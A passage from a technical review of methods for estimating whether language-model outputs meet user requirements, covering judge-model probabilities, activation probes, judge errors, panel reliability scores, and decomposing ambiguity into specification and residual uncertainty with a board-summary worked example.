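- The number of beginnings to explore grows quickly with length. The experiments capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, and even so the average bounds for one model on toxic text were 0.68 and 0.91.

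The board summary could be several times longer than that cap, so sampling is the practical choice for it. BEAVER suits short outputs with a strict form, such as a category label or a yes/no field. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a chain of reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer that followed, so the bounds don't account for variation between chains.

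### Asking a judge model for a probability

Soft requirements need a judge, which receives the request, the output and one requirement. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes a full prompt for the judge. The prompt tells the judge to ignore weaknesses outside the requirement, and to count a prohibition as met only if the forbidden element is entirely absent. The judge returns 1 or 0 with a short reason, so a clear case and a nearly even one can get the same score.

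The judge's token probabilities can recover some of the difference. We give the judge two options, A for "met" and B for "not met", and compute

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the judge checks a draft against the ban on names and gives A a probability of 0.72, B 0.08, and other tokens, such as the start of an explanation, the remaining 0.20. Then p is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90. Without the division, we would report 0.72 and count the 0.20 on other tokens as doubt about whether the draft meets the requirement.

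The probability of the verdict token has to be read before the judge writes out any reasoning. Afterwards, it is usually close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. To keep the benefit of reasoning, one can run the judge several times and use the share of "met" verdicts as the estimate, though this takes more compute.

The model can also state its confidence as a number. This needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any model, but the number may not match how often the model is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers, where the judge had to pick the better answer. The stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and the token probabilities by 0.27. But in the group where the judge's stated probability that the first answer would win averaged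 0.69, that answer won only 46% of the time. Picking the better of two answers is a different task from checking one requirement, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold there.

### Averaging over a 0 to 10 rating

Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, combine a stated rating with token probabilities. They were building robots that learn a person's preferences, and needed the probability that the person would like a given book. When they asked GPT-4o mini for "True" or "False", it gave one of the two an extremely high probability even when it was wrong. They asked instead how much the person would enjoy the book on a scale from 0 to 10, read the probability pᵢ of each possible rating i, and took the average:

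p = Σ (i/10) pᵢ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, 10

They interpret a rating of 8 to mean that the person would say yes 8 times out of 10.

For the goal of the board summary, the question might be "If ten board members read this summary beside the full report, how many would call it an accurate account of what mattered?" Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 9, 0.3 to 8, and 0.2 to 3. With the ratings divided by ten, the weighted average is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06, or 0.75. Using only the most likely rating would give 0.9 and leave out the one-in-five chance of a 3, which would indicate a serious problem.

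Asking for a rating probably helps because it gives the model more than two possible answers, so doubt can show up as a middling rating or as probability spread over several ratings. Silver and colleagues report that this reduced the problem in their experiments, but they give no figures. They used ratings to predict tastes, not to check outputs, so it is an inference that ratings would also help with requirements.

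Ratings can also be misleading because they measure degree, and some requirements are either met or not. A judge might give a summary that contains one employee's name 9 out of 10 for avoiding names, even though it fails the requirement. Asking how many of ten readers would say "met" reduces this problem, but a yes/no question is safer for prohibitions. Some models also write "10" as two tokens, so a first token of "1" could mean either 1 or 10. Using a scale from 0 to 9 and dividing the rating by 9 avoids this ambiguity.

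### Training a probe on internal states

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome from them. The usual version is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using outputs that people or programs have labelled as meeting the requirement or not.

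A probe can run before generation, on the activations from the request, or afterwards, once the model has also read the output. Each prediction takes almost no compute, but the method needs access to the model's internals and labels for each kind of requirement. Labels are easiest to get for hard requirements, because a program can produce them. Once the output exists, however, the same program can check it directly, so hard requirements don't need a probe after generation.

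### How the estimators performed on instructions

Heo and colleagues compared how well several of these estimators distinguish responses that follow an instruction from responses that don't. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and tested four models, which were Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Llama 2.

They tested six estimators. Three come from questioning the model about the response: a stated score from 0 to 9, the probability of the option "Follow instructions", and the same probability normalised as above. The other three use the probabilities of the response's tokens: the probability of the whole response, a version adjusted for length (perplexity), and the average entropy per token. The last three give one number for the whole response and can't be applied to a single requirement.

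On IFEval itself, the six estimators did little better than guessing, and often worse, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.61. The probability of the whole response had the highest AUROC, probably only because wrong responses were often longer and longer responses have lower probabilities. For the smaller Llama model, wrong responses averaged 298 tokens and correct ones 241.

The researchers found two more problems with the test. First, the stated score also reflected how well the response did the rest of the task. The smaller Llama model gave an average of 7.4 to good responses that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor responses that followed it, a gap smaller than the reported variation around each average. This is unsurprising, because the prompt asked for an overall quality score. The paper calls this score "verbalized confidence", but the prompt never asked how sure the model was that the response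 followed the instructions. Second, the models' mistakes differed in severity, so some models had errors that were easier to detect.

To separate these effects, the researchers built new test sets. For the controlled version, GPT-4 wrote correct, clearly wrong and subtly wrong responses to the same prompts, all of roughly equal length. One prompt asks for a short resume that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The clearly wrong response has neither word, and the subtly wrong one has only "Hanson". The realistic version used responses from five models at their natural lengths. In both versions, the researchers kept only responses that GPT-4 rated highly for task quality, and gave every model the same responses to assess. They also trained linear probes on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

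The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models, each averaged over instruction types. "Easy" means telling correct responses from clearly wrong ones, and "hard" means telling them from subtly wrong ones.

| Estimator | IFEval | Controlled, easy | Controlled, hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Normalised yes/no probability | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
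| Raw "yes" probability | 0.45–0.51 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.43–0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Whole-response probability | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Token entropy | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Probe | not tested | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Once the lengths were similar, the probability of the whole response performed worse than guessing. Normalising the "yes" probability takes no extra computation, and it helped all four models on both controlled sets and three of them on the realistic set, with no change for Mistral. The probe was best on clearly wrong responses, which suggests that the activations contain information that the models' answers about the response leave out. But no estimator passed 0.62 on subtle errors. People most need help with these, because a single wrong name in a summary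 is harder to notice than a completely ignored word limit.

Results also varied by type of instruction. The next table shows four types, again with the range over the four models. The success rates and the column for the six estimators come from IFEval. The probe columns show results for a middle layer of each model on the controlled sets.

| Instruction type | Success rate | Six estimators | Probe, easy | Probe, hard |
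|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 41–55% | 0.45–0.59 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Format | 66–78% | 0.39–0.62 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.50–0.68 |
| Start or end phrase | 22–67% | 0.30–0.70 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Punctuation | 10–24% | 0.45–0.58 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.34–0.64 |

Following an instruction and recognising a violation are separate abilities, as the results for punctuation instructions show. The models rarely obeyed these instructions, but on the easy controlled set their stated scores separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73, about as well as for other types of instruction. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models have learned normal punctuation too thoroughly to leave it out.

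The values for individual instruction types are noisy because the test sets were small. The realistic set had 12 examples of instructions about the response's language, which left about four for testing. The probe's AUROC on those ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the model and layer.

A larger limitation is that the study covers only hard requirements. The researchers chose these because a program can check them correctly, which keeps a judge's errors out of the labels. But for a finished output, a program would also be more accurate than every estimator in the table, so the study tests the estimators where we need them least. Their accuracy on a soft requirement, such as serving the board, could be better or worse. The researchers also used prompts about the response or its instructions as a whole, without naming individual requirements. The judging results of Ferraz and colleagues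 suggest that asking about one requirement at a time would have helped.

### What has changed with newer models

The four models in that study are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger judges, so the AUROCs for the stated score and the yes/no probability are probably out of date. Later work covers parts of the comparison, mainly the pass rates and the probes.

A high pass rate on a benchmark such as IFEval can overestimate the chance that a model will meet a constraint a user has just made up. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested models on 58 new constraints and found that most had overfitted to the small set in existing benchmarks and did worse on unfamiliar ones.

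Pass rates also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests five sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning left compliance with word counts about the same or improved it, but consistently lowered compliance with instructions to write in lowercase, avoid commas or answer in a given language. A plausible reason is that meeting a word count takes planning, while a single capital letter breaks a lowercase rule. This explanation is tentative because the instructions were grouped this way after the results were known, and the results cover only one family of models. Whatever the reason, a pass rate measured with reasoning off doesn't apply with reasoning on.

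Linear probes may also work less well on reasoning models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a model's activations before generation to predict whether it will succeed at a task. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. The activations seem to contain information about success that a linear probe can't fully use.

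*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tests something closer to requirements. A model writes about dishes, and probes are trained to predict from the prompt alone which of five ingredients it will leave out. With 900 dishes for training and 100 others for testing, the signal was modest and appeared only at some layers and for a minority of the ingredients. Results averaged over all the ingredients looked better. This can happen whenever a model nearly always meets one requirement and rarely meets another, because a probe can score well by learning only how often each is met, and nothing about the particular request. Calculating AUROC separately for each requirement exposes the problem.

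### The judge's own errors

When a judge checks the samples, the pass rate measures how often the judge accepts them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the drafts that name nobody and 30% of those that name someone. If 80% of drafts name nobody, the judge passes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2, or 82% of them. If only half name nobody, it passes 62.5%. Sampling more drafts narrows the interval around these pass rates but doesn't move them closer to the true rates. Correcting them requires drafts that people have labelled.

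The same errors affect the verdict on a single draft. When 80% of drafts comply, a draft that the judge accepts has a 93% chance of complying (0.76/0.82). With the same judge, the chance falls to 76% (0.475/0.625) when only half of drafts comply.

A judge's mistakes would do less damage if its confidence were low when it was likely to be wrong. But *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that judge models are systematically overconfident, and proposes training probes on the judge's activations to get better confidence estimates. According to the review in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), research on judges has mostly measured whether they agree with people and whether they favour long answers, certain positions or their own outputs. These measurements don't show how far to trust a judge's confidence.

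How well a judge's confidence predicts its errors can differ between requirements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests a model that picks from a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each. On five criteria, including factuality and how informative a dialogue was, the model's confidence predicted its errors worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.45. A few of these results may be accidents, because the five criteria were picked out after the results were known and some criteria had as few as five cases of either outcome. A field labelled "confidence" also need not be a probability. With K options and a highest probability of p, this model returned a confidence of (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), so a yes/no verdict with a probability of 0.8 had a confidence of 0.6.

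Agreement among several judges is another source of evidence. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the share of outputs on which all the judges agree, rather than human labels, to estimate how reliably anyone can judge a given requirement. If judges agree on nearly every output about the word limit but split on whether summaries serve the board, the second requirement probably needs a clearer question, or the user's meaning is uncertain. But judges who agree may all be applying the requirement wrongly.

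### Scoring the reliability of one verdict

Judge models learn from similar data, so several of them can agree for the same bad reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) starts from this problem and presents a score called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk). SCUR estimates, without using correct answers, how likely a panel's majority verdict on one item is to be wrong. In the paper's tests, the judges chose between two answers, A and B.

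The method first fits a statistical model to the probabilities that the judges give their verdicts. For item i, judge j and judging condition c, it assumes that

log-odds of choosing A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

Here qᵢ is the preference that the judges share on this item, aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to it, and bⱼ is that judge's general lean towards A. The conditions are changes that shouldn't matter much, such as swapping the order of the answers or using a stricter version of the instructions. Each condition has an effect δ_c on the whole panel and an extra effect κⱼ_c on judge j.

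From the fitted model, SCUR takes three warning signs:

- The average probability, as predicted by the fitted model, is close to 0.5, so the panel has no clear preference.
- The judges' own probabilities are uncertain, or differ from what the rest of the panel would predict for them.
- The predicted probabilities move a lot when the judging conditions change.

It converts each sign to a percentile among unlabelled items and combines the percentiles using a form of geometric mean. The result ranks verdicts by risk but is not a probability of error.

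Only the third sign, sensitivity to changed conditions, can expose a unanimous mistake. In one example, every judge preferred answer A, but people had preferred B. The votes did not indicate a problem, but the item ranked at the very top of the reference set for sensitivity, so its overall SCUR was 0.967.

Across five benchmarks, SCUR separated wrong verdicts from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simple measure, the entropy of the panel's average probability. The panels were wrong on 27% of items on average, but on 14.7% of the half with the lowest SCUR. When the half was chosen by entropy instead, they were wrong on 17.4%. On items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR also had the highest average AUROC.

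SCUR improves on entropy only slightly, and the improvement is least certain on LLMBar, the benchmark about following instructions, which matters most here. The panel was wrong on 37% of the LLMBar items. SCUR reached an AUROC of 0.654 on this benchmark, compared with 0.640 for the best simple measure. This difference is well within the variation between repeated trials, each of which had only 83 test items.

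To use SCUR for requirements, we would replace "A is better" with "the requirement is met" and vary the wording of the question or the order of the options. The experiments didn't test judgments of single requirements, so this is also an inference. A simpler version, which needs no statistical model, is to ask the judge about the ban on names in three different wordings and distrust the verdict if it changes. This will still miss an error that the judge makes under every wording, and Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias.

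A judge can also decline to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is too uncertain first searches the web for evidence, then passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The uncertainty threshold is set using examples labelled by people, to keep the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give below a chosen level. A web search could help there because the judge is checking whether answers are correct, but it would not help with the board summary, where the evidence is in the attached report.

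### Matching the estimators to the board summary

For each requirement, the best estimator depends on whether a draft exists yet.

| Requirement | Before a draft exists | For a finished draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | pass rate, checked by a judge | judge with a 0 to 10 rating, or a person |
| Word limit | pass rate, checked by a word counter | word counter |
| Ban on names | pass rate, checked by a staff list and a judge | staff list, then a judge's yes/no probability |
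| Output format | pass rate, checked by a parser | parser |

Length deserves the most drafts before generation because models fail it most often. *ConInstruct* (2025) compares seven models on six types of constraints, and the models satisfied length constraints least often. Length is also one of the easiest requirements to check once a draft exists.

The judge that evaluates the goal needs the incident report as well as the summary. Without the report, it can assess whether the summary reads well but can't detect that the summary omits the plant's closure. The judge that checks the ban on names needs only the summary and the rule, and a shorter input contains less text that could distract it.

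Suppose a draft has 112 words, parses as JSON with both keys, and contains no name from the staff list. The word limit and the output format then have satisfaction probabilities of 1. The judge's figures from the examples above are 0.90 for the ban on names and 0.75 for the goal. The component risks are therefore 0 for both hard requirements, 0.10 for the ban on names and 0.25 for the goal. The two zeros are about as reliable as the programs that produced them, but the other two risks are based on a judge's uncalibrated estimates.

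## Requirements that are unclear, missing or in conflict

The satisfaction probabilities so far assume that we know what each requirement means. A new draft of the board summary might have 105 words in the "summary" field and 30 in "actions". It meets the 120-word limit if the limit applies only to the "summary" field, but breaks it, at 135 words, if the limit covers both fields. The word counter returns a definite answer because it applies only one of these readings.

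A judge model makes the same kind of choice less visibly. Suppose the draft mentions "the shift manager on duty that night". A judge that takes the ban on names literally might answer "met" with a probability of 0.98, but that is only the probability that the draft meets the requirement as the judge read it. Running the judge again won't reveal the ambiguity if it reads the requirement the same way each time, as models tended to do with the incomplete questions in the study by Goloburda and colleagues.

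To include doubt about the reading, we can list the possible readings z of requirement j, weight each by the chance that the user meant it, and average:

pⱼ = Σ P(z) pⱼ(z), summed over the readings z

If there is a 70% chance that the user meant the word limit to cover only the summary, and the draft meets the limit under that reading but not under the other, the probability that it meets the limit is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7. Relying on the word counter alone would have given 1. A hard requirement can therefore still have a large risk of failure after a program has checked it. The difficult part is finding the possible readings and estimating how likely each one is.

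### Comparing answers across clarifications

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write the readings. Their method has three steps:

1. A model writes several clarifications of the input, each of which settles what is unclear. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" refers to the US.
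2. The model under test answers each clarified version several times.
3. A model groups the answers by meaning, and we compare the spread between clarifications with the spread within them.

The spread is entropy, as in semantic entropy. Pooling the answers to all the clarified versions gives the total, which splits into two parts:

H(pooled answers) = average H(answers to one clarified version) + spread between versions

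If the question was clear, clarifying it doesn't change the model's answers, so the spread between versions is close to zero. If the question was unclear but the model knows every president, it answers each version consistently, and nearly all the spread is between versions.

The researchers tested whether this spread identifies unclear inputs, using GPT-3.5 to answer them. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some with several interpretations. AmbigInst pairs ambiguous instructions written by ChatGPT with clear questions. The table gives AUROCs.

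| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| The same, using the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much depends on the clarifications. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after reading a Wikipedia page or two, so a model writing clarifications from memory misses them. AmbigInst is closer to our problem because its ambiguities are in the instructions, but they are very explicit, so 0.813 is probably optimistic for real requests. A model could easily think to ask whether a word limit covers both fields, but it is much less likely to guess that this board counts job titles as names.

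Hou and colleagues also suggest showing the clarifications to the user as options when the spread between them is above a threshold. In a second round of the experiment, they clarified the already clarified inputs and found much less spread, which suggests that one round of questions usually settles most of the ambiguity the model can detect.

### Splitting the uncertainty into three parts

Uncertainty in the data is traditionally called aleatoric, and uncertainty in the model is called epistemic. Hou and colleagues call the spread in answers between clarifications aleatoric, since a better model wouldn't remove the ambiguity in a question. They treat the spread within clarifications as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but concede that this holds only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

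Vashurin and colleagues object to the second label because an outcome can be random even when the question is clear. A perfect model of a fair coin would still give heads and tails a probability of one half each. Calling that spread epistemic implies that training a better model would reduce it, but it wouldn't.

Their alternative starts from a model's expected loss. Let p be the true probabilities of the outcomes given the request as written, and q the model's probabilities. If outcome y occurs, the loss is −log q(y), which is larger when the model gave y a lower probability. The split then takes three steps.

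First, separate what a perfect model would lose from what this model loses on top:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the model's probabilities are right and positive otherwise, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. H(p), the entropy of the true probabilities, remains even with a perfect model.

Second, suppose the user reveals the intended reading z. A perfect model would then use the probabilities p_z for that reading, and its expected loss would be H(p_z). We don't know in advance which reading the user will name, so we average this loss over the possible readings to get the residual aleatoric uncertainty, Σ P(z) H(p_z).

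Third, subtract this from H(p). The difference is the reduction in loss that a perfect model can expect from learning the user's intent, which the paper calls specification uncertainty. Putting the parts together gives

expected loss = Σ P(z) H(p_z) + [H(p) − Σ P(z) H(p_z)] + D(p‖q)

The terms are, in order, residual, specification and epistemic uncertainty. Asking the user reduces specification uncertainty, and a better model reduces epistemic uncertainty. Neither reduces residual uncertainty, so the only way to avoid that risk is to decline to answer.

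Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers use several models as stand-ins for them and have another model generate the readings. The residual part is the entropy of one model's answers to one reading, averaged over all models and readings. To get the specification part, they pool each model's answers over the readings, average the entropies of these pools, and subtract the residual part. The epistemic part is the entropy added by also pooling the answers over the models.

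With a single model, the epistemic part is zero simply because there are no differences between models to measure. The remaining equation is the same as Hou and colleagues', with different labels.

### A worked case with one model

Suppose that a question has two equally likely readings. Under the first, the model always answers A. Under the second, it answers A half the time and B half the time. Pooled over the readings, the answers are A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. In bits, which means taking logarithms to base 2:

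- total entropy: −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81
- residual: the average of 0 bits for the first reading and 1 bit for the second = 0.50
- specification: 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31

Asking the user therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.31 bits on average. It falls from 0.81 bits to zero if the user names the first reading, but rises to 1 bit if the user names the second.

A reduction in entropy also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the best answer without asking the user is A, which is right 75% of the time. After asking, A is right every time under the first reading and half the time under the second, which is still 75% on average. The paper's appendix gives a version of the split that counts wrong answers instead of using logarithms, which puts the specification uncertainty at zero in this case. That version is more useful for deciding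 whether a question is worth the user's time, because it shows whether the reply could change the answer.

Separating specification uncertainty from residual uncertainty requires clarifications of the question, because the answers to the original question can look the same in both cases. A model might answer A and B equally often because it is predicting a coin toss, which makes all of the uncertainty residual, or because the question has two readings that it treats as equally likely, each with a definite answer, which makes all of it specification uncertainty. The estimate of the specification part is too low if the model that generates the clarifications misses readings, and too high if it produces implausible ones.

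The split also assumes that clarifying the request leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged, since otherwise the losses before and after aren't comparable. An unclear output format can break this assumption. If the user had asked for "structured output" instead of JSON, the possible outputs would be JSON objects under one reading and bulleted lists under another. One way around this, which the paper doesn't test, is to take an existing draft and treat "met" and "not met" as the possible outcomes. Those stay the same whatever the user meant.

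### How well the split finds underspecified questions

Vashurin and colleagues tested the split on two sets of questions. For CoQAR-U, they took 1,000 questions about short passages and deleted the sentences that contained the answer, then checked whether each score could separate the damaged passages from the originals. On AmbigQA, they tried to separate 1,141 ambiguous questions from 830 clear ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input.

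Three groups of models answered: five fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma 4 model (E2B), five of a larger one (E4B), and four different models. The baselines were the traditional aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, computed with and without the clarifications. The table gives AUROCs, with the best baseline in the last column.

| Dataset | Models | Specification | Residual | Epistemic | Best baseline |
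|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQAR-U | Gemma E2B | 0.781 | 0.537 | 0.521 | 0.741 |
| CoQAR-U | Gemma E4B | 0.771 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.763 |
| CoQAR-U | four different models | 0.787 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.780 |
| AmbigQA | Gemma E2B | 0.658 | 0.510 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| AmbigQA | Gemma E4B | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| AmbigQA | four different models | 0.602 | 0.535 | 0.440 | 0.538 |

Specification uncertainty was best every time, but on CoQAR-U it beat the best baseline by less than 0.01 for two of the three groups. This is probably because deleting the key sentences cut the models' accuracy from around 90% to around a third, so ordinary uncertainty also rose and could be used to detect the missing information. On AmbigQA, the models were about as accurate on ambiguous questions as on clear ones (28% and 29% for Gemma E4B), so ordinary uncertainty hardly differed between them. A separate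 specification score therefore seems to help most when a request is unclear but doesn't seem difficult, as with the word limit.

Specification uncertainty also works with a single model. It was still the best score for each of the four models on its own, with AUROCs of 0.77 or 0.78 on CoQAR-U and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA.

On the clear questions, the researchers also measured how well each score predicted wrong answers. The best traditional score, computed without clarifications, beat each of the three parts in all six combinations of dataset and models. Generating clarifications is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to ask the user something than for predicting errors once the request is clear.

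Generated clarifications also cannot replace the user's own. On the damaged passages, choosing the answer with the highest average probability over the five clarifications raised accuracy from about a third to 46% or 47%, which is only about half the accuracy on the original passages.

### Scoring the request separately in agents

Generating clarifications and sampling answers to each one takes dozens of model calls. That is a lot of computation for an agent, a model that acts in many steps, such as searching a shop and clicking on products. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation, in which the agent writes two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how likely the chosen action is to help complete the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0, if the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, if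 critical details are missing. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

The paper tests five models on two simulated environments, an online shop (WebShop) and a household (ALFWorld), with half of the tasks made underspecified. A shopping request might lose its colour, for example, or a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of tasks in which the agent asked that really were underspecified, and the share of underspecified tasks in which it asked. These are averages over the five models:

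| What the agent reports | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in its history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Request uncertainty and action confidence | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because with half the tasks underspecified, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67. In ALFWorld, the new method decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for always asking. In the shop, only 49% of its decisions were correct.

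The prompts also differed in more than the extra number. All the agents could ask for clarification, but the new prompt had a firm rule for when to ask and told the agent to be "meticulous" about anything left open. Some of the gain may come from these instructions rather than from splitting the score.

The threshold doesn't transfer well between models either, evidently because the same request uncertainty means different things for different models. In ALFWorld, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking and its F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07.

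Matsnev also finds that how the steps' confidences are combined into one score for the task can matter more than how the agent produced them. In ALFWorld, multiplying GPT-5.1's confidences gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for distinguishing successful tasks from failed ones. But replacing the confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed tasks took more steps, and a product of more numbers below 1 is smaller, so the product mostly measured the number of steps. (The paper's formula also takes a root that would cancel most of this effect, but the reported results for random numbers fit only a plain product.) Multiplying scores over lists of requirements of different lengths could likewise give a score that seems to measure confidence but mostly measures the length of the list.

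### A task clarity score for robots

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, go a step further and combine a clarity score with an estimate of success. Their method, CURE, scores a robot's plan for an instruction such as "give me something to drink". It asks a language model whether the instruction is enough to infer one object and one target location. The score A is 0 if so and 1 if not, so a higher "task clarity" score means a less clear task. A faster version uses a small trained network, which returns a value between 0 and 1. With the weights from the paper, the overall uncertainty is

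U = 1 − (1 − 0.6A) p + 30S

where p is the expected success rate of the plan and S measures how unlike the training tasks this one is. For a familiar task (S near 0) with p = 0.9, U is 0.10 if the instruction is clear and 0.64 if it isn't.

The factor (1 − 0.6A) roughly stands in for the probability that the robot chose the reading the user meant. But the researchers tuned the 0.6 to suit their tasks, and the yes/no score gives an instruction that fits two objects the same penalty as one that fits ten. They also note that U isn't calibrated against actual success rates.

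On kitchen tasks, the yes/no clarity score alone had a rank correlation of 0.433 with success, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The best earlier method, KnowNo, which uses the probability of the model's preferred plan, reached 0.336. Combining the yes/no score with the other two terms raised the correlation to 0.466. A second measure was how much success improves when the robot asks for help with its most uncertain tasks. On this measure, clarity alone did slightly worse than KnowNo (0.371 against 0.395), and the combination did much better (0.547). Clarity and the chance of success evidently carry different information, at least on tasks that include ambiguous instructions by design.

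### Requirements that conflict

Two requirements can each be clear but impossible to meet together. *ConInstruct* tests this by adding contradictions to 100 detailed instructions. In one example, an email must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the stronger models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, compared with about 67% for always answering "yes". Conflicts between different types of constraint were harder to detect than those within one type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 74.6% on conflicts between types and 92.7% on conflicts within a type. Conflicts in real requests are probably harder to detect than those in the test, because the annotators revised any test conflicts that were open to argument, such as "must be brief"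 combined with a limit of 150 to 200 words.

Models that could recognise conflicts often didn't mention them. Given instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best of the models tested, alerting the user in 45%. When prompted to look for conflicts and ask about them, the models also asked about instructions that had none. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the instructions with one conflict and about 40% of those with none. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest false alarm rate, at 22%. Newer models may well behave differently.

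An undetected conflict distorts the pass rates of both requirements. Suppose the user in our example had added "State who is responsible for each action", which conflicts with the ban on names. A model might name people in 60% of its drafts and leave them out in the other 40%. The new requirement would then have a pass rate of 0.6 and the ban on names a pass rate of 0.4. These rates look like ordinary unreliability, though no draft meets both requirements. *ConInstruct* reports that models are more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints comes later, so moving a requirement within the request could change both rates without changing what the user wants.

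The drafts sampled to estimate the pass rates can help expose the conflict. If the two requirements were independent, a draft would meet both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance that none of twenty drafts met both would be about 0.4%. Finding none is a strong sign that the requirements interfere with each other. They could still be compatible but too difficult for this model to meet together, so a person has to check the pair.

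Whether the two requirements conflict can depend on how we read the ban. If it covers only literal names, "the maintenance lead will replace the valve" meets both requirements. If it covers anything that identifies a person, no answer can meet both.

### Scoring the clarity of each requirement

All of these studies give the whole request a single clarity score or a single verdict on whether it contains a conflict. Hou and colleagues come closest to scoring its parts, since they can clarify the instruction or the question separately. Extending their method to score each requirement is untested, but the calculation is the same. We generate several readings of one requirement, check the draft against each, and split the entropy of the "met" and "not met" verdicts.

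Here is the result for the draft at the start of this section, with uncertainties in bits. As before, the limit has a 0.7 probability of covering only the summary. The example assumes that the ban on names has a 0.6 probability of being literal and a 0.4 probability of covering anything identifying. It also assumes that the judge gives the draft a satisfaction probability of 0.98 under the literal reading and 0.10 under the broad one. The goal has only one plausible reading, with a satisfaction probability of 0.75.

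| Requirement | Satisfaction probability | Total uncertainty | Specification | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Word limit | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Ban on names | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Output format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The draft is about as likely to meet the goal as the word limit, but the two need different treatment. Asking the user one question would settle the word limit. A person has to read the draft to check the goal, because clarifying the request wouldn't help. A single clarity score for the request would show that something was unclear, but not what to ask.

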